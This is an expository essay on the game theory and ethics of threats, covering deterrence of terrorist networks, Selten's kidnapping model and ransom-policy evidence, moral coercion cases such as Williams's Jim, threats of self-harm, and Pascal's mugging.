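Trager and Zagorcheva argue that deterrence can work against terrorists. Many American officials and scholars had decided after the attacks of September 2001 that it was useless, because terrorists seemed irrational, willing to die and impossible to find. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, militant groups usually rank their goals and choose means to suit them, and will work with groups whose beliefs they oppose when it is useful. A large attack also needs financiers, suppliers and other helpers, many of whom value their money and freedom more than the attackers do.

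Threats are more likely to deter such people early in a plot. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 1,000. On the eve of the attack, with a 90 per cent chance of success, only an expected penalty above 900 would deter him. Two years earlier, when the chance was 5 per cent, anything above 50 would have been enough. Early stages are harder to detect, but a lower chance of detection or a milder punishment can be enough to deter him then.

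Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring people who would risk everything for a cause by threatening the cause itself. This requires an outcome that both sides prefer to all-out conflict. Most groups on the American list of terrorist organisations care chiefly about a local struggle, in which the United States may have little at stake. The United States can offer to stay out as long as a group doesn't help al-Qaida, and threaten to back the local government if the group does. The threat doesn't require finding every member, since aid to the group's enemies sets back its goals wherever its members are hiding. Strong commitment makes the threat more effective, because people who value a goal very highly don't want to take even small risks with it.

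Trager and Zagorcheva's main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of the group's political goals, and could stop doing so if it cooperated with al-Qaida or with Jemaah Islamiah, a militant network in South-East Asia. Trager and Zagorcheva think this pressure might even make the group supply intelligence on people linked to al-Qaida. Attacking every militant group alike would instead encourage cooperation with al-Qaida, since a local group that expects to be attacked anyway loses nothing by joining forces with it.

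A concession gives the state this kind of leverage only if the state can take it back. It can withdraw autonomy or end a ceasefire, but releasing prisoners generally gives it no such leverage, because a highly motivated group isn't afraid of their recapture. Concessions may also encourage other groups to demand the same, and a group that seems to have given in may be using the time to prepare a larger attack.

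Trager and Zagorcheva also describe a bargain that limited violence without ending it. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon to try to break Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement fighting its forces there. Hundreds of rockets fell on northern Israel during the operation. An American-brokered agreement then committed Hezbollah not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies not to attack Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli forces in Lebanon. In the winter of 2005–06 Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the limits had generally held. The following July, Hezbollah raided across the border and fired rockets at Israeli towns, and a five-week war followed. Ten years of partial restraint is still a substantial result, though Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 had also removed Hezbollah's main reason for fighting there.

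START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed the idea that governments should tailor deterrence to the values of different parts of a militant network. It found illustrative examples but no more systematic evidence from violent extremist groups. If members stay mainly for one another's company, as Abrahms argues, endangering their official goal gives them little reason to stop, but threatening to break up the group might persuade them.

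### Rulers and the people they rule

A threat to hurt a country's population works on its ruler much as a threat to demolish a house works on an attacker. It depends on the ruler caring about the people or needing them to vote, pay taxes or fight. Otherwise, their suffering barely affects his decision. A president who faces an election next year has a strong reason to stop the bombing of his cities. A dictator who pays a loyal guard with oil revenue can let the bombing continue, and may even gain from it if people blame the country bombing them and rally behind him.

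Pressure weakens further when it has to pass through several parties. Israel's bombardment in 1996 drove 400,000 Lebanese north. The refugees burdened the Lebanese government, which could press Hezbollah for concessions or ask Syria to do so. Hezbollah also risked losing the support of the people it claimed to defend. Each party had to care enough to press the next and have the power to do so. The bombardment led to an agreement to limit the fighting, well short of the surrender Israel wanted.

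Elected governments are often easier to coerce. Kydd and Walter note that the United States withdrew its soldiers from Lebanon after a 1983 suicide attack on a Marine barracks, and that the Philippines recalled its troops from Iraq nearly a month early after extremists kidnapped a Filipino lorry driver. But democracies don't always yield to attacks on civilians. Britain, for example, did not yield when Germany bombed London in 1940. In an earlier book, *Bombing to Win* (1996), Pape found that bombing civilians had rarely won concessions from any kind of government, and that threatening a government's military plans worked better. Someone trying to coerce the oil-rich dictator would similarly do better to threaten what he depends on, such as his guard's pay or the port that ships his oil.

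## Kidnapping and ransom

A kidnapper who wants money needs only one person who loves the hostage and can pay. The yielding condition explains why that person pays, but not how much the kidnapper can demand or whether taking the hostage is worth the risk. The German economist Reinhard Selten addressed both questions in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976), using a game between a kidnapper and the hostage's family. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) restates and extends this game.

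### Selten's game

The game has five steps.

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he doesn't, the game ends.
2. He hides the hostage and demands a ransom, D.
3. The family offers an amount, B, between nothing and D.
4. He may kill the hostage because the offer is too low, even though this gains him nothing. The chance of this is a × (1 − B/D), where a is his readiness to kill. If a is 0.25, he kills with a 25 per cent chance when the family offers nothing, 12.5 per cent when it offers half, and never for this reason when it offers everything. If he keeps his temper, he makes a rational choice between releasing the hostage for B and killing the hostage.
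5. The police catch him with probability k.

| Outcome | Kidnapper | Family |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| He releases the hostage and escapes | B | −B |
| He releases the hostage and the police catch him | −X | 0 |
| He kills the hostage and escapes | −Y | −W |
| He kills the hostage and the police catch him | −Z | −W |

W is the family's loss if the hostage dies. In the earlier notation, W is the harm to the hostage multiplied by the weight the family gives that harm. The family loses nothing in the third row because the police return the ransom. Z is at least as large as X, since the courts punish a killer at least as heavily.

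Selten solves the game by working backward from the last move. Killing the hostage would neither bring the kidnapper money nor reduce his punishment, so he releases the hostage whenever he chooses rationally. A family that was sure of his self-control would therefore pay nothing. The threat works only because a is above zero, which means he might lose control and kill the hostage.

The family compares the cost of a higher offer with the danger of a lower one. It does best to pay in full whenever the demand is no higher than

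a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − k)

If the kidnapper asks for more than this amount, the family offers less than he demands and accepts some risk. If he asks for far more, the family offers nothing. He therefore demands exactly this amount. His expected gain is a/(1 + a) × W − kX, and he takes a hostage only if that gain is positive.

Suppose the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing £1 million, a is 0.25 and k is 0.2. If the kidnapper demands £250,000, paying in full has an expected cost of £200,000, because the family has a one-in-five chance of getting the money back. Offering half has an expected cost of £212,500 and offering nothing £250,000, so the family pays in full. If he demanded £300,000, the family's best response would be to offer £175,000, with a 10 per cent chance that he would kill the hostage.

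The next table varies the family's concern and the kidnapper's readiness to kill. Capture costs him £600,000, so his expected punishment is £120,000 throughout.

| Family's loss, W | Readiness to kill, a | Best ransom demand | Expected gain | Does he kidnap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | 0.25 | £125,000 | −£20,000 | no |
| £1 million | 0.25 | £250,000 | £80,000 | yes |
| £2 million | 0.25 | £500,000 | £280,000 | yes |
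| £1 million | 0.1 | £114,000 | −£29,000 | no |
| £1 million | 0.5 | £417,000 | £213,000 | yes |

If a family's concern doubles from £1 million to £2 million, the ransom doubles too. The kidnapper's expected gain more than triples, because his expected punishment stays the same. Of the first three families, he leaves only the least concerned one alone. A family would be safer if it could hide its concern, though few families can do this.

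A kidnapper also gains from seeming ready to kill, even if he isn't. Selten treats killing the hostage as irrational, which is reasonable for a kidnapper who has one hostage and never kidnaps again, but less so for a gang with several hostages, which may kill one to make the other families pay quickly.

If better policing raises the chance of capture from 0.2 to 0.4, the ransom in the model rises to £333,000, because the family is more likely to get its money back. But the kidnapper's average takings stay at £200,000 while his expected punishment doubles to £240,000, so he no longer kidnaps. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper releases or kills the hostage. Releasing the hostage remains his best choice if the police are more likely to catch killers. But if they are more likely to catch kidnappers who release their hostages, perhaps because the hostages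 can describe them, killing can become rational, and the family has no assurance that paying will save the hostage.

### A promise never to pay

A government might stop kidnappers from profiting by announcing that it will never pay ransoms. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to study when a government would want to commit to this policy and how much it should spend on making kidnapping attempts fail.

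The government's interests change once someone holds a hostage. Before a kidnapping, announcing that it won't pay does the government no harm and may deter kidnappers. Afterwards, the announcement has failed to prevent this kidnapping, and paying may do less harm than letting the hostage die. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), a review that covers Lapan and Sandler's model, explains that the government doesn't know in advance how much harm refusing will do, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture. Suppose a government rates the harm from paying at 50, counting the later kidnappings it expects to encourage. It refuses to pay for a hostage whose death it rates at 30, but wants to pay for an ambassador whose death it rates at 80, so kidnappers who understand this will look for ambassadors.

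American governments have had this trouble. Jenkins's *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) dates the no-concessions policy to March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September held two American diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said at a press conference that he would not give in to blackmail. Within hours of hearing this, the captors killed both men and a Belgian official. In the 1980s the Reagan administration nevertheless secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get Americans in Lebanon released. The captors let hostages go one at a time while kidnapping others. Deals with states continue more openly. Blake's *Paying for hostages' release involves moral risks* discusses one in which Iran returned five Americans and President Biden agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian money.

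Whether an announcement deters also depends on the kidnapper's alternatives. Let s be the chance that an attempt to seize someone succeeds, v the chance that somebody then pays, M the value of the ransom, N the value to him of a hostage nobody pays for, and L his loss if the attempt fails. He stays at home if

s × [v × M + (1 − v) × N] < (1 − s) × L

Suppose half of attempts succeed, and the kidnapper values a ransom at 100, an unpaid hostage at −10 and a failed attempt at −30. He is deterred only if he thinks the chance of payment is below about 36 per cent. The announcement therefore deters him if he knows about it, believes it, and doesn't expect relatives, employers or another government to pay instead. Now suppose he values the publicity from an unpaid hostage at 40. Even a promise he fully believes won't deter him, because his expected gain from success is 20 and his expected loss from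 failure is 15. *Terrorism and game theory* makes a similar point about fanatical groups, which may gain publicity or martyrdom even when a hostage mission fails. Guards and fortified embassies can still deter such a group, or at least stop it, because they make an attempt less likely to succeed whatever the group wants.

### What happened to countries that refused

The best statistical support for refusing concessions comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper compares the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union, and with ten countries, including France, Germany and Spain, whose governments reportedly pay. Its model of kidnapping counts lets the underlying rate change at dates estimated from the data. The paper estimates that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more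 kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26 to 57 per cent more between 1978 and 2013, depending on the group of countries.

The groups differ less in practice than their governments' policies suggest. Jenkins reports from the same study that terrorists won concessions in 10.7 per cent of American cases after 2001, compared with 23.8 per cent for the ten paying countries. Before 2001 the American figure was 23.1 per cent, higher than the paying countries' 20.2 per cent. Some of those concessions came from other governments, so the figures don't show how often the US government itself made concessions.

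Jenkins doubts that a policy of refusal deters kidnappers. RAND, the research organisation he works for, studied the question in the 1970s and found little connection between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. The Global Terrorism Database, which START maintains, lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, therefore have the highest totals. This is weak evidence against the policy, because the figures don't account for how many people from each country were abroad, or where they were. The American total also averages only about eight a year.

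Two other studies found no sign that terrorists pick nationals of countries that pay ransoms. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton's *Held Hostage* (2015), which Jenkins summarises, examined kidnappings by jihadist groups and found no noticeable increase in kidnappings of French citizens, despite France's reputation for paying. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covered 1,185 Western hostages from 32 countries and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped.

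Both studies did find large differences by nationality in what happened to hostages. According to Loertscher and Milton, jihadist groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of other Westerners. New America found that eight in ten hostages from the European Union came home from jihadist captivity, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Joel Simon, who has studied how governments respond to hostage-taking, told the radio station WFDD that the data conclusively show that countries that pay tend to get their hostages back alive.

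One kidnapping comes close to a controlled comparison of paying and refusing ransom. Al-Qaida's North African branch seized a Swiss couple, a German woman and a Briton, Edwin Dyer, and demanded ransoms for all four. Howdle (2021) recounts in *The Poland-Belarus Border Crisis* that the Swiss government paid $3.2 million and the couple survived. The German woman also survived, and security experts believe her government paid. Britain refused, and the captors killed Dyer.

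Policy probably doesn't explain the whole difference in survival. Jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain and had reasons to kill their citizens for revenge or propaganda. According to Jenkins, jihadist groups killed 32 per cent of their British hostages and other kidnappers killed 6 per cent, under the same British government policy. But many of the other kidnappers wanted cash, which private parties could pay. France was also an enemy of the jihadists, yet far more of its hostages came home.

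### Why the studies disagree

Kidnappers often don't know whom they are taking. In war zones they seize whoever is within reach, and criminal gangs sell captives on to terrorist groups. A government's policy can't influence whom kidnappers take if they don't know the victim's nationality, but it can affect what happens to the hostage once they find out. Some groups do seem to choose victims by nationality. Howdle cites a leaked American cable in which a hostage broker said his group was not interested in Americans, presumably because their government doesn't pay.

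The studies also address different questions. Brandt and colleagues test whether successful demands lead to more kidnappings, while New America examines whether victims come disproportionately from countries that pay. Loertscher and Milton raise the possibility that ransom money lets a group kidnap more people of every nationality, in which case both findings could be correct. A country's refusal to pay would then protect its own citizens only slightly, while its payments would endanger people from every country. This only partly reconciles the findings, because Brandt and colleagues also argue that refusing to pay limited the kidnapping of Americans and Britons in particular.

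Kidnappers may not mainly want money. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay that favours paying, argues that most terrorist kidnappers begin with political demands and ask for money later as a "Plan B". Islamic State reportedly demanded 100 million euros for the American journalist James Foley, but according to the essay, the group probably did not seriously want the money. Groups also hold hostages as shields against bombing or to discourage foreign investment. Brandt and colleagues accept that Americans and Britons will remain targets for such reasons, and claim only that paying ransoms would make matters worse.

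When a government refuses to make concessions, kidnappers may find someone else who will pay. After the Argentine government refused in the early 1970s, guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government did give in, releasing 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused, but kidnappings there continued. By the middle of the decade, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the suppression of the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means. According to the security news site HSToday, the decline in Latin America reinforced the belief that refusing concessions worked.

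The effect of force is also uncertain. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings in the period they studied. They attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. People who welcome martyrdom may not fear being killed, though they may still fear the destruction of their group.

All these estimates are less reliable because governments that pay usually deny it. The case that paying encourages kidnapping still seems stronger than the case that refusing stops it. Jenkins leans the same way but admits he is "on soft ground".

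### The relative, the state and the potential victim

Even people who accept the same figures could disagree about whether to pay. Suppose kidnappers take 100 of a country's citizens if its government refuses to pay and 187 if it pays, based on the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. Suppose also that they kill 47 per cent of hostages if the government refuses and 12 per cent if it pays, which are Loertscher and Milton's rates for Americans and other Westerners respectively. These numbers come from different studies, and attributing the whole gap in survival to policy favours the case for paying. On these assumptions, 47 hostages die if the government refuses and about 22 if it pays. Finally, suppose that the ransoms finance attacks that kill 40 other people, a figure invented for this example.

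| Who decides | What they count | If the government pays | If it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Chance that this hostage dies | 12% | 47% | pay |
| Potential victim | Deaths among hostages | 22 | 47 | pay |
| State counting all victims | Deaths among hostages and from attacks | 62 | 47 | refuse |

A hostage's relative is a group-motivated agent whose concern is for one hostage. She may accept that paying a ransom encourages kidnappers to take more victims and still pay, because she gives little weight to strangers.

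The state's answer depends mainly on how many deaths the ransoms lead to. Paying saves lives overall if they lead to fewer than 25, and refusing does if they lead to more. An essay in the World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) argues that paying probably leads to more deaths than refusing, since militants had received an estimated $125 million in six years and could spend it on weapons. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen reached a similar conclusion about a Danish couple and their three children whom Somali pirates were holding. He argued that refusing would do great harm, but that paying would do more because it encouraged piracy. Neither argument includes an estimate of deaths per ransom, which the calculation requires.

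Governments also find it hard to treat a hostage as one life among many. MercatorNet's *Is it ethical to pay ransoms?* points out that states spend millions rescuing a sailor in trouble, but won't always spend as much on safer railway crossings. Refusing to save a known person seems to put a price on life. Unlike refusing a rescue at sea, refusing to pay a ransom may protect other people, but nobody knows who they are yet, and their families don't appear on television.

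In *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (2016) asks what policy people would choose for a new society before anyone had been taken hostage, if they didn't know whether they would ever be captured. Her approach is contractarian, meaning that she judges a rule by whether rational individuals would agree to it. In her simplest case, the kidnappers want only money, release hostages when paid and otherwise almost certainly kill them. A consistent ban on payment might then deter nearly all kidnapping, so a planner maximising total welfare would probably choose one. Finkelstein thinks an individual might still want to keep the option of buying his freedom, because the harm to him would be so grave if he were captured.

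Her individual needs another reason to disagree with the planner. If he faces the same risk as everyone else and weighs each harm by its probability, a ban that nearly eliminates kidnapping is good for him too. He might disagree if he gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or if he is a war reporter whom kidnappers would seize under any policy. In the table he disagrees because he ignores the people whom the ransoms help to kill. His choice also depends on the survival figures. If refusing raised the death rate only to 24 per cent, hostage deaths would be 24 under refusal and 22 under payment, and he would probably prefer refusal because it spares 87 people from captivity.

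Finkelstein also argues that a ban is unnecessary if the state can always increase the penalty for kidnapping, because harsher penalties would deter kidnappers while leaving families free to negotiate. But her simplest case assumes weak law enforcement and little chance of prosecution, and in Becker's model even a very severe penalty deters little when conviction is that unlikely. Her alternative depends on police who can catch kidnappers, and a country with such police would have less kidnapping with or without a ban.

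## Moral agents who weigh consequences for everyone

A kidnapper who seizes a banker's daughter relies on the banker's special attachment to her. He can use any hostage against an impartial altruist, because she gives a stranger's life the same weight as her own child's. Utilitarians, the best-known agents of this type, hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone equally.

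The pressure on the altruist grows with the number of hostages, so a threat against many people can work even if it is not very credible. Suppose she would lose 30 by complying and each hostage would lose 20 if harmed. With four hostages, she yields if refusing raises the chance of harm by 40 percentage points, but with a thousand, a rise of 0.2 points is enough.

A moral agent who weighs consequences for everyone finds demands for money especially hard to refuse. She counts the threatener's gain as well as her own loss, so by her reckoning, paying loses only the extra good the money could have done elsewhere. But she is harder to force into harming others than a self-interested agent is, because the threatener has to threaten a greater harm than the one he demands.

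### Choosing between harms to other people

The philosopher Saba Bazargan analyses threats of this kind in *Moral Coercion* (2014). In his case HOSTAGE, a villain has captured fifty innocent people and will kill them unless you kill her enemy, who is also innocent. If you do, she will release all fifty.

Bazargan defines moral coercion as deliberately forcing someone to choose between two harms to different third parties, where one harm is worse from an impartial standpoint. The coercer makes it impossible to prevent both harms, so that the victim has a moral reason to choose the lesser one, as the coercer wants. The victim can choose a harm by inflicting it, enabling someone else to inflict it or allowing it to happen. In a variant of the HOSTAGE case, a bank robber threatens to kill a dozen people if you interfere, so you comply by doing nothing.

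Some cases are borderline under this definition. If a villain threatens to kill a stranger unless you pay her $1,000, Bazargan calls the coercion only partial, because paying wrongs no third party. A mother who robs a bank to save her kidnapped child may have a moral reason to do it, but she probably acts out of love. Bazargan accepts that the boundary is unclear in this case.

HOSTAGE is active moral coercion, because the villain makes a conditional threat. In passive moral coercion, the villain makes no threat but arranges the situation so that the victim can't prevent both harms. Using human shields is one example. Another is Bazargan's case ALLEY, in which thirty children are trapped at the end of an alley. The villain, on a roof above, can't get a clear shot at her enemy, so she throws a bomb towards the children, guessing that a passer-by will grab it and throw it in the only direction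 that saves them, towards her enemy. Credibility and assurance don't matter, since the bomb is already in the air. A reputation for ignoring threats wouldn't have protected the passer-by either, because nobody threatened him.

In both forms, the coercer turns the victim's goals against themselves, which Bazargan calls "hacking" the victim's aims. A blackmailer can exploit an adulterer only because the adulterer wants to keep his affair secret. In HOSTAGE, the villain takes fifty people because you care whether they live. If you hadn't cared, and she had known it, she would have had no reason to take them. Judged by your own goals, you would have done better without those goals. That is true only of this encounter, though. Concern for strangers may do a great deal of good when nobody is exploiting it.

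Bazargan thinks moral coercion can also trap people in a way that ordinary coercion can't. If a robber threatens to beat you, you are free to refuse out of pride, even if refusing is foolish, but you aren't free to refuse when morality requires you to save the fifty.

### Liability, and letting evil succeed

Suppose the passer-by in ALLEY throws the bomb and kills the villain's enemy. Bazargan compares this with a case in which the bomb is left over from an old war and happens to roll off a roof. The passer-by faces the same choice and may not know which case he is in. Having only two bad options reduces his responsibility in both cases, and Bazargan argues that being coerced doesn't reduce it further.

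The woman the passer-by kills has done nothing to lose her right not to be harmed. Bazargan therefore thinks that she may defend herself against the passer-by, and that he may owe her estate compensation, even if throwing the bomb was his duty. She must direct her defence at the villain if she can, because the villain is more responsible. The passer-by becomes liable only when she cannot reach the villain.

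This kind of liability gives an impartial altruist little reason to refuse. If she shoots the enemy in HOSTAGE and someone defending him then kills her, 48 more people survive than if she had refused.

Many people nevertheless feel that giving in lets evil succeed. Bazargan explains this feeling through the common view that killing someone intentionally is worse than killing them as a foreseen side effect. The passer-by only foresees the woman's death, but the villain intended it and did much to bring it about. Bazargan argues that the passer-by should therefore weigh her death as heavily as an intentional killing. A death from the accidental bomb doesn't get this extra weight, so throwing the villain's bomb is worse.

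The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that a person's reason not to kill intentionally concerns only that person's own intentions. On his view, the villain's intention would give the passer-by no extra reason to refuse. Bazargan replies by imagining two worlds that are alike except that everyone obeys such moral constraints in one and everyone violates them in the other. If other people's obedience had no value, we would have no reason to prefer the first world. This is a good argument that their obedience has some value, but it doesn't establish that the passer-by should give a death intended by the villain as much weight as one he intended himself.

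Even if Bazargan is right, the villain can compensate by taking more hostages. If an intended death counts three times as much as a foreseen one, the villain needs to threaten four people instead of two. Bazargan also allows people some freedom to refuse to be used, but only when the two harms are close. A strict utilitarian would not count the villain's intention.

### Responsibility for what someone else does

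Bernard Williams had made a broader objection in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he co-wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In his best-known example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers to discourage protest. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a man called Pedro will shoot all twenty.

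Utilitarians think Jim should obviously shoot. Williams accepts that shooting may be right, but doubts that it is obviously right. He thinks the utilitarian calculation omits the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians instead accept what Williams calls negative responsibility. On this view, if Jim refuses knowing that the outcome will be worse than if he shoots, he is responsible for that outcome, even though Pedro pulls the trigger.

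Williams grants that Jim may be responsible in some sense for the twenty deaths, but denies that Jim would make Pedro shoot by refusing. If the captain claimed that Jim's refusal left him no alternative, he would be lying. Williams finds it more revealing to consider how Pedro's projects affect Jim's decision. A utilitarian's duty depends on what other people will do if she refuses, so anyone who can make refusal bad enough can direct her. The villain in HOSTAGE exploits this, whereas the captain was going to kill the villagers anyway and gains little from Jim's help.

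A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* tests Williams's distinction by asking whether a donor should care if drought or government graft caused a famine. A utilitarian donor has a reason to care, even though the starving need food either way. Her generosity won't make a drought worse, but officials may steal more grain if they expect foreigners to replace it. So she should care whether the person causing the harm will react to her choice.

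This suggests the most natural utilitarian reason to refuse a threat, which is that yielding invites more threats. Williams was suspicious of appeals to remote effects. He thought people often accepted very implausible ones because they delivered the respectable answer. He considered two that might change Jim's decision:

- Jim might suffer terribly after shooting someone. Williams replies that a utilitarian must regard guilt about the right act as irrational, and that one man's feelings weigh little against the villagers' lives.
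- Jim might set a bad precedent. This requires other people to hear of what he did and to be in a position to copy it, and his situation is too unusual for that.

Williams adds that a precedent does harm only through confusion. People in Jim's situation would be right to copy him, and people who copy him in a different situation have misread his example. But this argument doesn't cover extortion, because a villain who hears that Jim yields to threats can use that fact without being confused about anything.

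For refusing to be better, complying must still encourage enough further killing to outweigh the lives it saves. Suppose the villain in HOSTAGE will certainly carry out her threat. Fifty people die if the target refuses, and one dies if the target complies. If complying prompts another villain to make the same threat to someone who also complies, only two people die in total. If the next target refuses, 51 die, which is worse than if the first target had refused. A utilitarian who expects later targets to refuse should therefore comply unless she thinks the chance of prompting another such threat is above 98 per cent. The answer could easily change if there are several likely imitators.

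### People who threaten to harm themselves

An impartial altruist also cares about the person making the threat, so that person can use himself as the hostage. The philosopher Johann Frick (2016) imagines Jones, who has no dependents or friends, coming to your door with a pistol and threatening to kill himself unless you pay him $20. Frick thinks you should pay, because you would prevent something awful at trivial cost.

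A utilitarian can hardly disagree. If Jones's death would be as bad as losing $1 million, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that he means it, refusing has an expected cost of $100. By the same reasoning, she should give a kidney to a healthy man who would otherwise shoot himself, or paint the fence of a neighbour who threatens to smash his own grand piano. Critics find these duties absurd and count them against utilitarianism.

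Their argument depends on who can prevent the harm. As Lai (2026) puts it in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, people are generally responsible for their own well-being when they can protect it without unreasonable burdens and barriers, and a mere threat can't transfer that responsibility to someone else. Jones can save himself by simply putting the pistol down. If he were threatening to shoot another man, Smith, then Smith couldn't save himself so easily, and you should pay. A utilitarian would treat the two cases the same if the deaths would be equally bad and equally likely.

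The argument applies only if Jones is thinking rationally. Someone whose illness makes him suicidal does face a serious barrier to looking after himself, and other people should help him. Lai adds an exception for people resisting injustice. Suppose prisoners refuse food until they get medical treatment that the authorities already have a duty to provide. Because of that duty, and because the prisoners' unjust conditions can count as an unreasonable barrier, the authorities can be responsible for the harm the prisoners do to themselves.

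Some utilitarians may accept that they should pay Jones. Letting a man die over $20 because he could have saved himself is unattractive, and we rescue swimmers who ignored the warning flags. The kidney case is harder to accept.

The effect on future threats gives a utilitarian only a weak reason to refuse a man who sincerely threatens to kill himself unless he is paid. He can't safely repeat the threat from house to house, because the first refusal may lead to his death. But if everyone were known to pay, that risk would disappear, and sane people might make such threats for a living. A general rule of refusing might therefore save lives by discouraging threats, or lead to more deaths if desperate people kept making them. Nobody has evidence on which effect would be larger.

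### A tiny chance of a vast harm

The threats so far have been believable, but a threat doesn't need to be believable if the number of victims has no limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and claims that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3^^^^3 simulated people.

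The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each raised to the power of the next, about 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The stranger's story is almost certainly false, but adding a few symbols makes the number of victims far larger without necessarily making the story much less probable. Yudkowsky worried that an AI that assigned probabilities to hypotheses by how simple they were to describe might take the threat seriously when a person would dismiss it.

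Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaces the threat with a promise and works through the arithmetic. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who values each extra day of happy life equally, without limit. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days is worth as much to him as the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal values that offer at 100 days, a net gain of 99, so he hands over the wallet.

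The calculation is the same for a threat. If the mugger threatens other people with 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, and an altruist thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that refusing will cause it, the expected harm from refusing is 100 days of misery, compared with 1 day from giving up the wallet. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the mugger might kill the people even if he got the money. If she thinks that is equally likely, the threat gives her no reason to pay. But the two probabilities have to be almost exactly equal, because with 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, she will pay if refusing raises the probability by more than one in 1,000 quadrillion.

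Self-interested people can also be victims of Pascal's mugging, since Bostrom's Pascal is thinking of his own happiness. But most of them believe they have only one ordinary lifetime to lose, while an altruist's possible losses grow with every person the mugger claims he can hurt. The mugger may not need to claim magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, relying on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

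### Shrinking the numbers

An altruist can resist by capping the stakes, so that no outcome counts as worse than some fixed amount. Suppose she sets the cap at the loss of all the remaining days of everyone now alive. If 8 billion people have an average of 15,000 days left, that is 120 trillion days. At Bostrom's odds the expected loss is then about 0.012 of a day, so she keeps her wallet. But losses beyond the cap count for nothing, so she would give no additional weight to the generations who would never be born if humanity died out, and many altruists care about them a great deal.

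Another is to make the probability fall as the promise grows. Baumann (2009), in *counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal does this early in the conversation, when he considers the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue and give him a formula. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days at

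1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

The expected gain can then never reach a millionth of a day. The mugger responds that his boss has arranged for a huge number of colleagues to make the same promise, and that this number grows exponentially with x. This makes the expected gain unlimited again. Pascal can choose a steeper formula, but his only reason for doing so is that he wants to keep his wallet.

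A very steep formula also makes him unable to learn. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives a stranger's claim a probability so small that he still dismisses it after the stranger snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears.

A utilitarian could instead ignore any chance below a threshold, such as one in a billion. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. Hiller and Hasan reject it as a general policy, partly because anyone can divide a serious risk into negligible pieces. For example, the chance that a mugger will hit you in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but you still have good reason to step back because the total risk is serious.

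Their own solution is that remote possibilities cancel out. For every minute chance that Pascal will gain a vast reward by paying, there is an equal chance that he will gain one by not paying, perhaps from another magician who rewards thrift. The mugger mentions only the first chance. They also argue that his request is evidence against his claim to unlimited powers, because someone with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money.

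The point about evidence is persuasive. Exact cancellation is harder to believe, since Yudkowsky had observed that any small difference would dominate the decision. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal has no reason to think either side is larger. That seems right when a mugger in a dark alley offers no evidence, but less so when a threatener can offer even slight evidence.

### Which threats a utilitarian can refuse

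The table compares the replies on four threats. The last is HOSTAGE with a dying villain, where nobody else will ever learn what happened.

| Reply | HOSTAGE, with others watching | Jones and his $20 | Pascal's mugging, as a threat | HOSTAGE, in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the threats that yielding will invite | refuse if enough are likely | usually pay | unclear | comply |
| Follow a rule, or cultivate a disposition, of refusing | refuse | refuse, if that rule is best | refuse | refuse, and fifty die |
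| Cap the stakes | no help | no help | refuse | no help |
| Discount tiny probabilities | no help | no help, unless he is almost certainly bluffing | refuse | no help |

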